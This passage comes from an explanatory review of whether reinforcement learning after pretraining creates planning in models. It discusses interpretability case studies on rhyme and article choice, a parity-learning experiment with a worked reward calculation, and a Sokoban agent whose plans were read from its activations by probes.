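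The base model's failures are more informative. On the tetrahedral numbers problem, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. On another problem, its target was Python's "max" function when it should have sorted a list. Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refines planning that already exists, mostly by helping the model select the right target. Two case studies are limited evidence for that conclusion, but they directly support the view that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built.

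The line-break results support the same conclusion. Ma and Rui found that the line break controls the rhyme in only one model, Gemma3 27B, and Maar and colleagues could also steer its base version at the line break. Reward training therefore didn't create this mechanism, though it may have strengthened it.

The higher planning scores after post-training are harder to interpret, because every measure of rhyme planning rises with a model's ability to rhyme. A post-trained model may just be better at recognizing that the prompt calls for a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen's mixed results suggest that familiarity with the task also matters. The base models did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a task that resembles ordinary text. Choosing between "is" and "are" required arithmetic, which post-training emphasizes. The base models could do that arithmetic, since they wrote the right number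 even after the wrong verb.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reward training. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with other methods, and the Qwen team wrote in its 2025 technical report that it trained its smaller Qwen3 models, including all five that Hanna and Ameisen studied, by distillation from larger ones. These planning studies also don't train the same base model separately with PPO, GRPO, DPO and process rewards, so they cannot show whether a longer training horizon produces more planning. To test that, researchers would need to train models from the same starting weights on the same prompts, then run the same causal tests on each one.

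Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, a reason why reinforcement learning might matter. Pretraining uses teacher forcing, so a model that fails to plan for "an" never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and has to continue from the mistake, and a reward for the whole response can penalize the result.

### When reward training is clearly the cause

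Small, controlled problems make it easier to separate the effect of rewards from that of pretraining. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples worked through the bits step by step, and the others gave only the answer. When the worked examples were rare, next-token prediction alone could not teach the task without enormous amounts of data or computation. Models that then received reinforcement learning did learn it, and their responses became longer.

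A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one example in ten is worked out, and the model has learned to imitate this mixture, so it works through the bits 10 percent of the time. It is always right when it does, and otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the first token of a worked solution has an advantage of +0.45, and the first token of a guess has −0.05. If the trainer repeatedly samples responses and trains the model on only the correct ones, the odds of a worked solution double each round, and its share rises from 10 percent to 18, 31, 47 and 64 percent over four rounds.

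This works only because the reward for the answer is also applied to the first token, so those who stress whole-response rewards are right on this point. But the model could already work through the bits, and a stored bias towards starting that way would be enough to explain the improvement. The result therefore clearly shows outcome-sensitive choice. It doesn't require a hidden plan, because the model writes its intermediate steps into the response.

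Reward training can also produce internal planning from scratch, at least in a game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game. The paper reports that probes could read the agent's intended movements and box pushes from its activations. Altering these representations changed what the agent did, so it was using them to choose its actions. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved.

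The Sokoban result is much stronger evidence that rewards can cause planning than any of the comparisons between base and post-trained language models, because the agent had no pretraining in which it could have learned to plan. But the agent also had advantages that a language model lacks. Its network was recurrent, so it could refine a plan over several rounds of computation before each move, whereas a transformer passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. The agent also had to look ahead to solve Sokoban reliably, while a language model can often wait until the last word of a line to choose a rhyme.
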